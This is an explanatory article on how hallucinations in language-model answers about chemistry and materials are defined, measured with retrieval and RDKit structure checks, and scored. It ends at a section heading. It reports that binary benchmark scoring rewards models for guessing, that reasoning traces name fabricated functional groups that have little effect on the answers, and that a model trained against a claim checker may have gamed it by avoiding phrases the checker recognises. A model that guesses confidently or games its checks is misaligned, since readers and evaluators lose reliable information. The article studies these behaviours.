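# Hallucination in language-model answers to chemistry and materials questions: how it is measured and why retrieval does not remove it

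## What is a hallucination in a chemistry answer, and how is retrieval meant to prevent it?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chemists and materials scientists use them to look up properties, explain reactions and summarise papers. The models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that no source supports, usually called hallucinations. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of papers or database records (the corpus) and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question.

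Suppose someone asks a system of this kind to describe aspirin, and the search turns up two passages. One describes aspirin as a carboxylic acid. The other comes from a data sheet with two digits of the melting point swapped, so that it reads 153 °C where it should read 135 °C. The model answers:

> Aspirin contains a carboxylic acid group. Its molecular formula is C₉H₈O₄. It also contains an amide group. It melts at 153 °C.

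| Claim | True of aspirin? | Backed by the passages? |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a carboxylic acid group | Yes | Yes |
| Its formula is C₉H₈O₄ | Yes | No |
| It contains an amide group | No | No |
| It melts at 153 °C | No | Yes, by the misprint |

Carboxylic acids and amides are functional groups, sets of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Aspirin has no amide, but the mistake of saying it does sounds plausible because paracetamol, another common painkiller, has one.

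A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. It is a factual error if it is false, even when the retrieved passages support it, and it is unsupported if the passages do not back it, even when it is true. The formula is therefore correct but unsupported, the melting point is a factual error that a passage supports, and the amide is both false and unsupported. "Hallucination" is used for all three, so it matters which one an author means.

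Authors differ on what counts as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods but notes that it is also commonly used for text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *MOF-ChemUnity*, which presents a knowledge graph about the porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, uses it for confident responses "not grounded in any source". *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) even includes answers made up entirely of true statements if nothing in the training data supports them, on the grounds that their correctness is a coincidence. Definitions of an "extrinsic" hallucination also conflict. In an older scheme described in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, it is output that a reader cannot verify against the source, which would include the aspirin formula. *A comprehensive taxonomy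 of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines it as output inconsistent with the training data or with reality, which would exclude the formula.

An evaluator can test whether a source supports a statement without checking whether the statement is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) provides a framework for checking only whether a statement can be derived from an identified source. The 153 °C melting point passes this test, even though it is wrong according to a chemistry handbook. The formula fails because it can't be derived from the source, although the handbook confirms it.

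### Why models guess

Hallucinations arise partly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. False statements in that text cause some of them, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining pushes a model towards producing falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true.

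Their argument treats generating a statement as at least as hard as judging one. Take a pile of statements, half of them drawn from true text and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Now use the model to sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Call the share of statements that this procedure sorts wrongly m. The model's error rate when it generates text then obeys

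error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and V/E is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a melting point. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real frequency. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. If the sorting is no better than chance, m is one half and the bound is close to 1.

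Sorting works well where the text has a pattern, as spelling and grammar do. It works badly for arbitrary facts. For these the authors derive a rule of thumb: a pretrained model should get wrong at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, expect errors on at least a fifth of birthdays. Their examples come from obituaries and town meeting notes, not chemistry, but a melting point or a reaction yield that a single paper gives once in its experimental section looks like a fact of the same kind. (Aspirin, by this reasoning, is a generous example. It is all over the training text, and the amide mistake is far likelier for a compound that hardly anyone has written about.)

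None of this makes false answers logically unavoidable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never errs. The bound allows this because the model's probabilities differ greatly from those of the training text, which makes δ large. Cossio's taxonomy sets out a proof that every computable model must hallucinate on some questions, but that proof assumes each question has a single correct output, so it doesn't allow for an honest refusal.

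Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know the answer, but most benchmarks discourage this by awarding one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, more than 75%. Developers choose data and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a benchmark without a penalty favors models that guess when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it abstains.

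### What makes chemistry prone to such errors

One substance can have many names. Aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic acid and 2-acetoxybenzoic acid. Gupta, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation of Literature-derived Polymer Knowledge*, give the example of a common biodegradable plastic that appears in papers as "PLA", "poly(lactic acid)" and "polylactide". Facts about one material are therefore scattered under several names, and a model or search engine has to connect them.

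When a model writes out a molecule's structure, one wrong character can specify a different compound. SMILES notation writes a structure as a line of text, in which letters stand for atoms (most hydrogens are left implicit), an equals sign for a double bond, parentheses for a branch, and a repeated digit for a ring closure. Aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Changing the final O to an N turns the carboxylic acid into an amide, and the false claim in the example would be true of the resulting compound. Both strings are valid SMILES, so the error can't be detected from the notation alone. Models also process text in tokens, units that often span several characters. Kalai and colleagues blame tokens for mistakes in counting letters, and tokens may well cause similar mistakes with single characters in SMILES strings.

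Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* that anyone with a molecule's exact structure can check directly whether the molecule contains the functional group that a model attributes to it.

Numbers are harder to check, because many property values hold only under stated conditions. Water boils at 100 °C at normal atmospheric pressure but at a lower temperature on a mountain. The problem is worse for polymers. Gupta and colleagues give two example questions, neither of which has a single answer. The first is what gas permeabilities researchers have reported for films of a certain polymer family under different processing conditions, and the second is what one of those polymers breaks down into in acid and in alkali. A model can copy a value correctly but omit the conditions, and so give the reader a statement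 that is false for their sample.

### How retrieval works, step by step

Retrieval can add a fact to the model's input when it answers, such as a melting point that appeared only once in the training text or after training ended. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Chemistry* (2026), a survey, adds that models on their own have outdated knowledge and opaque reasoning, and that an answer tied to an external source can at least be checked.

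Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system cuts its documents into passages, or chunks. The simplest method uses a window of fixed length. Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, write the starting point of the i-th chunk as 1 + (i − 1)(L − o), where L is the chunk length in tokens and o is the overlap between neighbours. With a length of 256 and an overlap of 32, chunks start at tokens 1, 225, 449 and so on. Other methods break the text at paragraph or sentence ends where possible, or keep each chunk within one section of an article. Gupta and colleagues built a question-answering system on 1,028 papers about biodegradable polyesters called polyhydroxyalkanoates. They split the papers into 44,609 paragraphs, then joined neighbours from the same section into 10,665 larger chunks to keep each synthesis together with the resulting properties.

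Next, a separate model called an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in the polymer system). Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For example, "PLA degrades in compost" and "polylactide breaks down under composting conditions" should get similar vectors even though they share few words.

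The same encoder turns the question into a vector q. The system then compares q with each chunk's vector d, usually by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It keeps the k most similar chunks. Gupta and colleagues tried values of k from 2 to 8 and chose 8. Older keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. It is fast and easy to interpret but often misses passages that use synonyms. Many systems combine keyword and vector search, or add a second model that reorders the shortlist.

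The system then pastes the top chunks into the prompt next to the question. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes ways of feeding retrieved knowledge into a model's inner layers or its output probabilities, but pasting remains the most widely used method because it works with existing models without changing them. The model still generates its answer by predicting the next token, but the text it continues now includes the retrieved chunks.

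The last step is citation. In the question-answering demonstration of *Lit2Vec* (2026), a workflow for building a chemistry corpus, every retrieved paragraph comes with an identifier, title, authors and year. The answer cites specific paragraphs, so a chemist can go from a claim to the paragraph that is supposed to support it.

Unlike the vector retrieval described above, graph retrieval stores facts instead of passages. In the polymer system, a language model reads each paragraph and extracts triples such as "PHB – has property – Tg", where PHB is a bacterial polyester and Tg is its glass transition temperature, at which it changes from glassy to rubbery. Software then merges different names for the same thing into one node of a network. For a question about how the share of one building block, 3HV, affects the melting temperature of a copolymer, PHBV, the system follows links from PHBV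 to 3HV to melting temperature and gives the model the triples it collects along the way. This suits questions whose answer is spread over several papers. Vector retrieval keeps the surrounding prose, and with it more of the experimental context, but produces longer and more repetitive prompts. Hybrid systems such as the one in *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) give the model the results of both.

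### Where an error can enter

The corpus itself may lack the answer or contain a wrong one. In the aspirin example, the search found a relevant passage and the model copied it correctly, but the claim is false because the passage contains a misprint. The basic pipeline has no step that checks whether a passage is true.

Preparing papers for retrieval can also introduce errors. Amiri and Bocklitz warn that splitting text into fixed windows may separate experimental conditions from their outcomes, leaving a chunk with a yield but no temperature. When building its graph, the polymer system merges "3-armed PHB", "maleated PHB" and "PHB–Ag" into plain PHB. This makes the network better connected, but a branched polymer, a chemically modified one and a composite with silver may not share the properties of the ordinary material. And since a language model extracts the triples from each paper, it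 can extract them incorrectly before a user asks a question.

Ranking can also exclude the right passage. Cosine similarity scores passages by how close they are to the question in subject and wording, so a passage about a closely related compound can outrank the one with the answer. If the right chunk ranks ninth and the system passes only the first eight to the model, the model never receives it. Recall at k, the share of questions for which the expected passage is among the first k, measures how often this step succeeds. A retrieval failure occurs whenever the necessary evidence does not reach the model, at whichever step it was lost.

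A generation error occurs when the model receives the evidence but still gives a wrong or unsupported answer. Amiri and Bocklitz, who study only the retrieval stage, state that good retrieval alone does not guarantee factuality, citation accuracy or sound chemical reasoning. Irrelevant passages in the prompt can distract the model. It may combine two values that different laboratories measured under different conditions, or follow its training where that conflicts with the passage. It may also fill a gap from memory, as with the aspirin formula, and will sometimes recall an amide instead. The incentive to guess remains even when the prompt contains documents.

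A citation can mislead even when the cited document supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this support from whether the model actually relied on the document to produce the statement. For example, a model could state from memory that aspirin is a carboxylic acid and then cite a passage that happens to agree. A faithfulness score, the share of an answer's claims that the passages support, would count that claim as supported, but a model that answers this way will make a false claim when its memory is wrong.

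## How can a claim about a molecule be checked automatically?

Software can check three of the four claims in the aspirin answer from the molecule's structure alone. It can count the atoms to confirm the formula, find the carboxylic acid, and show that there is no amide. Checking the melting point requires a measurement, because nobody can determine it from the structure alone.

### Matching a pattern to a structure

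The usual tool is RDKit, a free software library for handling chemical structures. According to its documentation, RDKit turns a SMILES string into a molecule object, in effect a network with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The user then supplies a pattern in SMARTS, a notation that resembles SMILES but can also state conditions that an atom must meet. RDKit returns true if a set of atoms in the molecule fits the pattern and false otherwise. It can also list the matching atoms.

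Daylight's *SMARTS Examples*, a collection of patterns, gives `[CX3](=O)[OX2H1]` for a carboxylic acid. The first part means a carbon with three neighbours, the second an oxygen double-bonded to it, and the third an oxygen with two neighbours, exactly one of them a hydrogen. Aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, has two carbons with a double-bonded oxygen. The one near the start of the string doesn't match, because its other oxygen links it to the ring and carries no hydrogen. The one at the end matches, so the software returns true. The amide pattern, `[NX3][CX3](=[OX1])[#6]`, requires a nitrogen, which aspirin lacks, so the software returns false.

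A check can give the wrong answer if its pattern is too loose or too strict. Daylight's loosest pattern for a carbonyl group, `[CX3]=[OX1]`, matches ketones, but also acids, esters, aldehydes and amides. A checker that used it to test for ketones would accept the false claim that aspirin is a ketone. Daylight's carboxylic acid pattern requires a hydrogen, so it misses the same group in aspirin's sodium salt, where the oxygen has lost its hydrogen and carries a charge. Daylight lists a separate pattern that matches both forms, so someone has to decide whether "contains a carboxylic acid" should include the charged form.

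A simple pattern can be broader than chemists' definition of a functional group. *MolErr2Fix* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a collection of errors in model-written descriptions of molecules, includes a molecule in which a sulfur is bonded to one nitrogen and three oxygens. A model called this a sulfonamide, and the chemists who annotated the description marked it wrong. Daylight's sulfonamide patterns would also reject it, because they require the sulfur's fourth neighbour, besides the nitrogen and two double-bonded oxygens, to be something other than oxygen. A pattern that checked only for the nitrogen and the two double-bonded oxygens would have accepted the claim.

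RDKit also ignores stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, unless the user turns that check on. With the check off, a search for one mirror-image form of a molecule also matches the other, so it would miss another error from the same collection, in which a model gave the wrong mirror-image form of lipoic acid.

The method can check more than functional groups. *MolGVR* (2026), a framework for generating molecules from descriptions, uses RDKit to verify ring systems, the presence of particular elements, the number of times a group occurs, and whether a compound is a salt. Some families, such as steroid-like ring systems, can't be identified with a single pattern, so the framework uses special rules about how the rings connect.

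A language model can also be asked to judge such claims, but models are worse at reading structures than ordinary chemistry software. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, all with answers that RDKit can compute exactly. The best of 38 open-weight models got 47.5% right. Accuracy fell when the researchers rewrote a molecule as a different but equally valid SMILES string, even though the structure was the same. They did not test closed commercial models, which may well do better.

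### When a named group counts as fabricated

Li, Ren and colleagues used this kind of matching to build a claim checker and applied it to reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before their final answer. They tested four models on twelve tasks, with 16,107 responses from each. The tasks included writing a structure from a verbal description (caption-to-molecule), describing a given structure, and working out which starting materials would make a product.

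They sort errors by where the error appears and what it conflicts with:

| | Conflicts with the model's own text or the question's conditions | Conflicts with an outside reference |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning trace | The trace contradicts itself | The trace names a group that none of the relevant structures contains |
| In the final answer | The SMILES is invalid, or the molecule breaks a condition in the question | The molecule differs from the correct one |

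Errors in the left column are called intrinsic and those in the right column extrinsic. The overall hallucination score is a weighted sum of all four cells. Errors in the final answer carry 60% of the weight and account for most of the score, so the score is fairly uninformative about the reasoning. The measure of fabricated groups in the trace is more informative.

A functional group counts as fabricated if the trace attributes it to the molecule but it appears nowhere in the evidence for that task. When the task is to produce a molecule from a caption, the evidence is the groups named in the caption, the model's final molecule, and the correct molecule. When the task is to describe a structure, the evidence is only that structure.

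A rule-based program checks the claims without using a language model. It finds the names of functional groups and their synonyms in the trace. For caption-to-molecule questions, it sets aside groups that the trace mentions only as part of a precursor. For example, chemists make aspirin from salicylic acid, which has a phenol group (an OH on a benzene ring) that aspirin lacks. Without this rule, the program would treat a correct remark about aspirin's origin as a fabrication. The program then tests the remaining groups with RDKit.

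Suppose the caption describes aspirin, and the model writes this trace:

> The molecule has a benzene ring with a carboxylic acid and an ester. There is also an amide. The carboxylic acid sits next to the ester.

It then gives the correct SMILES. The program counts each kind of group once, however often the trace repeats it, which makes four: benzene ring, carboxylic acid, ester and amide. The first three are in aspirin. The amide is in neither the caption, the model's answer nor the correct molecule, so it is fabricated, and the per-claim rate is

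fabricated groups / groups claimed = 1/4 = 25%

Suppose the trace is the same but the model ends its SMILES with N instead of O, which makes its answer an amide instead of the correct acid. Because the amide now appears in the model's own answer, the program no longer counts it as fabricated, and the rate drops to zero. The carboxylic acid still passes because the correct molecule has one. The rule is deliberately lenient and catches only groups that appear in none of the structures, so it undercounts factual errors whenever the model's answer is wrong in the same way as its reasoning.

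The score also depends on the denominator. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) reports the percentage of molecules for which a model names at least one absent group, using 200 molecules and GPT-5 as the judge. By that measure, the first aspirin response counts as a failure, so a set of responses like it would score 100% instead of 25%.

One of the study's authors, who has chemistry training, reviewed 257 of the claims the program extracted and confirmed 249 (96.9%). Nobody counted the claims it missed. The rates therefore apply only to groups described in wording the program can detect, and fabrications in unusual phrasing go unrecorded.

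### Correct answers with fabricated groups

The most detailed results are for Chem-R, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, on 3,300 caption-to-molecule questions. It gave exactly the right molecule 41% of the time. In 13% of all responses, the molecule was right but the reasoning trace contained at least one fabricated group, so nearly a third of the correct answers came with a false description of the molecule. In one correct answer, the trace mentions nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none.

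Li, Ren and colleagues also report that 35% of all the traces on this task contained a fabrication, which makes it possible to fill in the rest by subtraction:

| | No fabricated group | At least one fabricated group |
|---|---|---|
| Right molecule | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong molecule | about 37% | about 22% |

About 32% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones have a fabricated group in the trace, so a correct molecule from Chem-R is very weak evidence that its reasoning is accurate. The correlation between the fabrication score and correctness was below 0.02 in magnitude. It was almost as weak for describing molecules (−0.04) and for finding starting materials (−0.05).

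The researchers tested whether Chem-R's answers depend on its reasoning by taking correct responses, replacing the functional groups named in the reasoning trace with wrong ones, and having the model write its answer again. Of 669 correct answers, 34 (5.1%) became wrong. When they corrupted the groups in the input instead, 276 of the same 669 (41.3%) became wrong. Chem-R evidently takes most of its information about functional groups from the question, and what it writes about them in the trace has little effect on the molecule it gives.

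The trace does affect the answer, though. In a larger set, replacing all of it with the trace for a different molecule made about 30% of correct answers wrong. Part of this effect comes from the fragments of SMILES that Chem-R drafts in the trace. Among correct answers with such a draft, swapping it for a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% wrong, compared with 5.7% for corrupting the names of groups. Li, Ren and colleagues conclude that the trace works as a scratchpad. The model uses some of what it writes there, but the readable chemistry around it is often wrong and mostly has little effect on the answer. This pattern varies between models. ChemDFM-R, another chemistry model in the study, drafted SMILES in only 8% of its correct traces.

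A fabricated functional group is a factual error whether or not the model relied on it. A chemist who reads "there is also an amide" could easily expect certain reactions as a result. The study did not test how readers use such claims, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

These four models are small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the problem lessens in larger models. The study had eight large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fill in a template of reasoning steps, such as the ring count or the reaction type, and checked every step by rule. On questions about whether SMILES strings are equivalent, the models' final answers were right 86.9% of the time on average, but every step matched the reference in only 29.9% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 94.3% and 61.0%.

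A single bad step fails the whole response, and the reference steps came from two other language models that had seen the correct answer, so the 29.9% isn't a fabrication rate. The reference steps went through rule checks, and experts audited 300 of them. The gap between right answers and sound steps also persists in models far larger than Chem-R.

### Why agreement between answers is a poor test

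Other methods need no structure. They ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The best-known, semantic entropy, measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) credits it to Farquhar and colleagues (2024) and explains that a model that gives many different answers probably lacks the information to answer correctly.

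To compute it, software sorts the sampled answers into clusters with the same meaning. If a fraction p of the answers falls into a given cluster, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over all clusters. Suppose ten samples all give aspirin's melting point as 135 °C. There is one cluster, p is 1, and H is 0. If five samples give 135 °C and five give 153 °C, H is ln 2, or about 0.69. Ten different answers give ln 10, about 2.30. The attraction is that this works for a melting point or a mechanism just as well as for a functional group.

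Li, Ren and colleagues measured semantic entropy by sampling ten responses per question. For most tasks, they treated two molecules as the same answer if their structures were similar enough. They compared the original four models and a retrained version of Chem-R. Semantic entropy did not separate the faithful models from those that fabricate. Average entropy ranged only from about 1.07 to 1.37, while hallucination varied several-fold, and models with higher entropy had a slight tendency to hallucinate less.

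That comparison uses five averages, so it does not show that entropy is useless for flagging individual answers. However, entropy is likely to miss fabricated groups, because in eleven of the twelve tasks the clusters consist of final molecules or sets of starting materials, and ten identical molecules give zero entropy whatever the traces contain.

Semantic entropy has a more general weakness: it fails to detect errors when a model is confidently wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes this as stubborn hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) took questions that models had answered with hallucinations and measured how often all the samples fell into one cluster, which makes the entropy zero. The share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents.

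Neither of those datasets is about chemistry, but the same thing could happen with the misprinted data sheet for aspirin, because a model that copies 153 °C from the passage will give that answer every time.

### Using the checker in training

Because the structure check is automatic, it can also serve as a training signal. Li, Ren and colleagues followed one line of models through four stages and measured the per-claim fabrication rate at each, averaged over the twelve tasks:

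| Stage | Fabricated share of claimed groups |
|---|---|
| General-purpose base model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 34.7% |
| After training on worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that rewards answers (the released Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning that also checks claims (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards responses that receive a higher reward. The third stage did not reduce fabrication, which follows almost directly from how the reward is defined. If the reward depends only on the answer, two responses that end in the same molecule receive the same reward, even if one of them reached it through an imaginary amide, so training does not favour the reasoning without the fabrication.

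The last stage changes the reward to one with four weighted parts: correct formatting (0.1), the right answer (0.4), a low overall hallucination score (0.4), and naming groups that pass the check (0.2). The model receives the part for the right answer only if the trace contains no fabricated group. In the aspirin example, the correct SMILES would add nothing to the reward because of the fabricated amide. A model could respond by naming no groups at all, so the fourth part rewards each verified group, up to five.

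Chem-R-Faithful produced traces with no detected fabrication in about 84% to 91% of responses, depending on the type of task, and its task scores did not fall. That is a large improvement for a modest amount of training (80,000 examples and 106 hours of processor time). But the result comes from a single training run on a single model, and the researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

Two things make the 4.3% harder to interpret. First, the program that computed the rewards also measured the result, so the model may have partly learned to avoid phrases that the program recognises. Second, Chem-R-Faithful writes its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of responses, compared with 14% for Chem-R. Since any group in the model's own answer counts as supported, a model can lower its fabrication rate by choosing a molecule early and then describing it, a possibility that Li, Ren and colleagues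 raise. The descriptions would be true of the molecule the model gives, which is of some use to a reader, but they would not be the reasoning that led to it.

### Other checks, and why their numbers don't compare

Three other projects score descriptions of molecules in different ways. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called Mol-Hallu that compares the scientific terms in an answer with those in a reference text. MolErr2Fix relies on errors that chemists marked by hand. *Trustworthy Molecular AI* (Cook and Masala, 2026), a paper from the ICCS conference on computational science, combines RDKit with checks on vocabulary and grammar.

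| Work | What decides whether a claim is right | Headline number | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ren and colleagues | The molecule's structure | 22.6% for Chem-R | Share of claimed groups that are fabricated (lower is better) |
| Li, Lv and colleagues | A reference answer and description | 25.6 to 62.2 | Blend of correct terms and matching words (higher is better) |
| Wu and colleagues | Chemists' annotations | 66.6% for the best model | How well a model names the types of error in a flawed description |
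| Cook and Masala | RDKit, a drug database and grammar rules | 2.56 for the best model | Average error in one calculated property |

Mol-Hallu starts from a database of 97,219 chemical terms. A term in the model's answer earns credit if it appears in the reference answer or in the general description of the molecule. The score for terms then joins a score for ordinary words, and the balance between them depends on the number of mistakes:

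precision = γ × (word score) + (1 − γ) × (term score), where γ = 1 − √(wrong terms / all terms)

If one term in four is wrong, γ is already 0.5, so the terms determine half of the precision. The final score combines precision with recall, the share of the reference answer that the model reproduced.

This makes Mol-Hallu more sensitive to chemical nonsense than measures of text similarity, but it still partly measures wording. In one example, the reference names two plants that a compound comes from, and the model's answer gives the plants as "pentahydroxy" and "benzoate", which are fragments of chemical names. The answer scores 78.9% on a common text-similarity measure and 43.3% on Mol-Hallu, which is still too high for a sentence with nothing true in it. A Mol-Hallu score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are false.

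The same ambiguity affects one of the paper's main findings. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 46.7, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 62.2. Li, Lv and colleagues take this as a sign that training for reasoning increases hallucination. It may, but R1's answers were also less similar to the reference wording, and Mol-Hallu doesn't separate the effect of false terms from that of a different style.

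Mol-Hallu checks claims against reference texts, so if a model correctly says that a molecule contains an ester and neither text mentions it, the model gets no credit. RDKit would confirm the claim from the molecule's structure. But Mol-Hallu can score claims about a compound's uses or natural sources, which cannot be checked from its structure.

In the paper's most useful experiment for structure-based checking, accuracy fell by about 21% when the researchers hid the drug's name in a question or replaced it with a misleading one, but by only about 5% when they removed the SMILES. The models had learned facts attached to drug names and made little use of the structure. A correct description of aspirin is therefore weak evidence that a model can read aspirin's SMILES.

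Wu and colleagues had chemists annotate five models' descriptions of 525 molecules, and the chemists found 1,193 errors. Wrong functional groups were the most common type, at 26.6%, followed by assigning the molecule to the wrong class, at 25.4%. RDKit can detect many of these errors. For example, one model described pentan-3-ol as 2-butanol with the formula C₄H₁₀O, which can be caught by counting the molecule's five carbons. Other errors are harder to express as a pattern, such as the claim that a compound is a derivative of the dye eosin Y.

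The percentages describe the mix of errors in this collection, not how often models make them. The benchmark measures whether models can catch errors, and in 2025 they were not good at it. The best score for naming the types of error present was an F1 of 66.6%, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. Models were far worse at correcting errors. Even when the prompt pointed out the faulty passage, no model's corrections agreed with the chemists' more than 12.5% of the time, according to a model judge. Newer models are surely better, but these results are a reason to prefer RDKit for any claim it can test.

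Cook and Masala had three models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. When asked about acetic acid, a Llama model identified it as formaldehyde, yet its answer received a perfect grammar score of 1.000. A vocabulary check might also miss the error, since "formaldehyde" is a valid chemical term. A structure check detects it because acetic acid contains a carboxylic acid group and formaldehyde does not.

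Their RDKit layer uses 21 functional-group patterns to sort claims into verified, hallucinated and omitted. To allow for variant spellings, it accepts names that differ by up to three letters. But "amide" and "amine" differ by only one letter, so the checker could confuse the two groups unless another rule keeps them apart. The paper gives examples and score distributions but no overall rate of false functional-group claims to compare with Chem-R's 22.6%.

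It does report errors in logP, the logarithm of a compound's octanol-water concentration ratio. TxGemma, a model for drug development, stated a value in 94.2% of the relevant outputs and was off by 2.56 on average, a factor of more than 300 in the ratio itself. But the reference values are RDKit's estimates from the structure, so a model that had memorised the measured value could still lose points where the estimate is poor.

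### What a structure cannot settle

All the RDKit checks need a defined molecule. Answers drawn from the literature usually give a name, which someone has to convert into a structure first, and a wrong conversion makes the verdict wrong.

Most polymers have no single structure to convert. A sample is a mixture of chains of different lengths, and its behaviour depends on those lengths, the order of the building blocks and its processing. Software can confirm that the repeating unit of the bacterial polyester PHB contains an ester, but it can do little to check a claim that depends on the 3HV content of the copolymer PHBV, because samples with 5% and 20% 3HV have the same functional groups.

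A different problem prevents automatic checking of measured values and reaction outcomes. No software can compute them exactly from the structure, so Bartmann and colleagues left solubility, biological activity and reaction products out of their benchmark. Claims about a mechanism, the sequence of steps by which a reaction happens, raise the same difficulty. RDKit can confirm that aspirin has an ester, but not that the ester breaks down first in a damp bottle.

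The limits of rule-based checks are clearest for experimental conditions. Guo and colleagues asked models to rank sets of reaction conditions. Rules alone could check properties such as whether a ranking was valid and complete, and 99.4% of the rankings passed. Only 11.6% agreed with the reference ranking, which the researchers needed to determine whether a ranking was correct.

A structure check also doesn't compare an answer with its sources, so it would pass the unsupported formula in the aspirin answer. These studies show that models often misdescribe molecules even when the final answer is right. The models were given captions, structures and questions about molecules, not retrieved papers, so the studies don't show whether passages from the literature would make such errors rarer.

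## How are errors scored in written answers about chemistry and materials?

Most answers about chemistry and materials are prose, and structure-matching software can check only a few of the claims in them. Evaluators check the rest against a reference text or the retrieved passages, or have an expert or another model judge them from background knowledge. These methods can give the same sentence very different scores.

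Take this sentence as the reference answer:

> Aspirin is a white crystalline solid that melts at about 135 °C.

One model gives exactly this answer. Another gives the same sentence with one digit changed, so that aspirin melts at about 185 °C.

| Scoring method | Answer with 135 °C | Answer with 185 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 1.00 | Probably close to 1 |
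| Faithfulness score, if the retrieved passage gives 135 °C | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness score, if the passage has a misprint and gives 185 °C | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chemist with a handbook | Correct | Wrong |

### Comparing an answer with a reference text

ROUGE-L is a common measure of word overlap. It uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If that sequence has L words, then

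precision = L / words in the answer

recall = L / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both aspirin sentences have 12 words, counting "°C" as one, and 11 of them match, so the false answer scores 11/12, or 0.92. The answer "135 °C" on its own is correct, but it scores only 0.29 because its recall is 2/12. Researchers who use ROUGE-L to label hallucinations often treat anything below 0.3 as wrong, so they would accept the false sentence and reject the short correct answer.

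*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the threshold against human judgement. Three people graded 200 answers to general-knowledge questions, chosen to include many cases where ROUGE-L and a model judge disagreed. According to the human graders, 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged as hallucinations (here, factually wrong answers) were wrong, compared with 74% of those the model judge flagged. Both methods caught about 96% of the wrong answers. The gap between 40% and 74% would probably be smaller in a random sample, where the two methods would disagree less often.

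Answer length also distorts ROUGE-L scores. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. When the researchers repeated sentences in the answers four times, without adding any facts, a hallucination detector's measured performance rose from 0.852 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It rose because ROUGE-L labelled more of the long answers as hallucinations, not because the detector had improved.

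Embedding similarity, the cosine similarity between the vectors of the answer and the reference, avoids some of these problems. "Aspirin's melting point is 135 °C" should score well against the reference even though they share few words. However, numbers have little effect on the vectors.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 synthetic questions about finance. A typical question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the two candidate answers differ only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. For three-digit whole numbers, the usual form of a melting point in Celsius, the average was 50.6%. The test compares answers with a question, not a reference text, so it doesn't give the exact similarity of the two aspirin sentences.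 But a score that depends on vectors from such encoders is unlikely to separate 135 from 185 reliably.

Measures that compare individual words by their vectors, of which BERTScore is the best known, don't solve the problem either. BERTScore matched a model judge's verdicts less well than ROUGE-L did in *The Illusion of Progress*.

### The faithfulness score

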